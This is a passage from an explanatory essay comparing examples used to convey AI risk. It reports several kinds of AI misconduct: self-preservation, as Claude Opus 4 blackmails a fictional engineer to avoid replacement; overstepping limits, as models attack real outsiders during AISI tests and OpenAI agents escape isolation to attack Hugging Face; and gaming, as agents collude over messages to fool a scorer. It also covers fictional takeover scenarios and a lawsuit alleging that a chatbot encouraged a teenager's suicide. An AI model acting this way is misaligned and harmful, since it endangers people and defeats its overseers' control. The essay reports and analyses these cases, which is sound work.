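### The newer examples

In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 worked as an assistant at an invented company. The model learned from the company's emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In most runs it threatened to reveal the affair. In June Anthropic tried similar scenarios on 16 models from several developers, and in one version Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both used blackmail 96 percent of the time.

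This was a new kind of typifying example, in which the company, the engineer and the affair were fictional but the model's response was real. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often blackmail would happen in a real office. Claude resorted to blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it said it believed the situation was real, compared with 6.5 percent of those where it said it was in a test. Dharna and colleagues mostly left staged tests like this out of their collection, because they wanted behavior that had surprised researchers who were studying something else.

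The blackmail test is a much more believable illustration of self-preservation than a planet of paperclips. But because the machine commits a recognizable crime with what looks like a motive, listeners can easily conclude that the danger is a spiteful AI, which is the idea the paperclip example was supposed to correct.

*Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that in the July 2026 incident, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" outside the test during trials at the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute said that no harm resulted. "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) describes the institute's replay of the scenario with one of the models, Claude Mythos 5. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, though when asked separately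 it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

Blame is harder to assign than in the old stories. Anthropic called the conduct a severe form of dishonesty but also pointed out in "An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident" (October 2026) that the test had run with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* ran under a headline saying that agents had gone "rogue" again, a word that puts the blame on the machines.

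That same month, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an offline environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) led *AISN #79*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, with this story and noted that members of Congress had demanded urgent action. The one-sentence statement about extinction that the center published in 2023 contained no example.

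Other campaigners have written new fiction. In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, which follows an invented company, OpenBrain, that uses AIs to speed up its research while racing against China. One of the AIs, Agent-4, develops aims during training that its makers did not intend. Staff find signs that it has deceived them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down. In one ending, the race continues and AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, people regain control of the AIs, but a small group gains enormous power.

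*AI 2027* shows how each of the four premises might come true, which the paperclip story doesn't do. But every added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a scenario depends on ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Critics can also check the dates, and if one is missed, some readers may reject the argument even if it doesn't depend on a particular year.

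Yudkowsky and Nate Soares went back to parables in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In one, birdlike aliens care deeply about having a correct number of stones in their nests, meaning a prime number, and two of them discuss whether other intelligent species would care about it too. The parable illustrates the orthogonality thesis by making readers consider that their own values might look as arbitrary to someone else as the paperclip maximizer's goal looks to them. The book also includes a longer story about an AI called Sable, which escapes from its makers after they set it to work on hard mathematics problems. The beginning of that story resembles Minsky's example.

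Adam Raine's death differs from all of these because there was a real victim. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that the company designed it to make users dependent. OpenAI denies responsibility, though it has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. If the parents are right about the design, this was an ordinary kind of misspecified goal, in which a company rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking.

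| Example | What goes wrong? | Who is at fault? | Who is hurt? | What remedy does it imply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail test | A model threatens someone to avoid replacement | The model and its developer | A fictional engineer | More testing, and less access to private messages |
| July 2026 incident | Models attack outsiders during a test | The developers, and perhaps the testers | Strangers, though the institute reported no harm | Sealed test environments and better training |
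| *AI 2027* | AIs that do research acquire their own aims | Companies and governments in a race | Humanity | Slower development and more openness |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Training produces goals that nobody chose | Anyone who goes on building | Humanity | An international halt |
| Adam Raine's death | A chatbot allegedly encourages a suicidal boy | The company, according to his parents | A named boy and his family | Age checks, parental controls and lawsuits |

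In most of these examples, the companies that train AI are at least partly at fault, whereas in the Midas story the fault lies with whoever makes the wish. The remedies still differ greatly, and parental controls, for example, would do nothing to restrain Agent-4. Raine's case has everything Best found in successful campaigns, including a blameless child, and warnings about children also did well in message tests. If Raine's death became the main example of dangerous AI, the public could demand much stricter rules for chatbots and ignore agents that do research inside a company, where no teenager uses them.

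Campaigners can also count real incidents, which they could not do with the paperclip story. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of AI agents misbehaving, gathered from public posts and sorted with a language model. According to the site, nobody has verified the reports. It rates the harm as negligible or minor in 79 percent of the incidents and severe in 121, or 3.4 percent. Only 217 involved reward hacking, the behavior the project is named after.

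The total could mislead people, as the missing-children campaigners' figure of nearly two million did. Someone who has just read about the attack on Hugging Face could easily imagine 3,607 attacks like it, but most of the reports describe an agent that did more than its user asked or made a mess that could be cleaned up. Unlike the campaigners, this site publishes the breakdown alongside the total, so readers who scroll down can quickly correct the impression.
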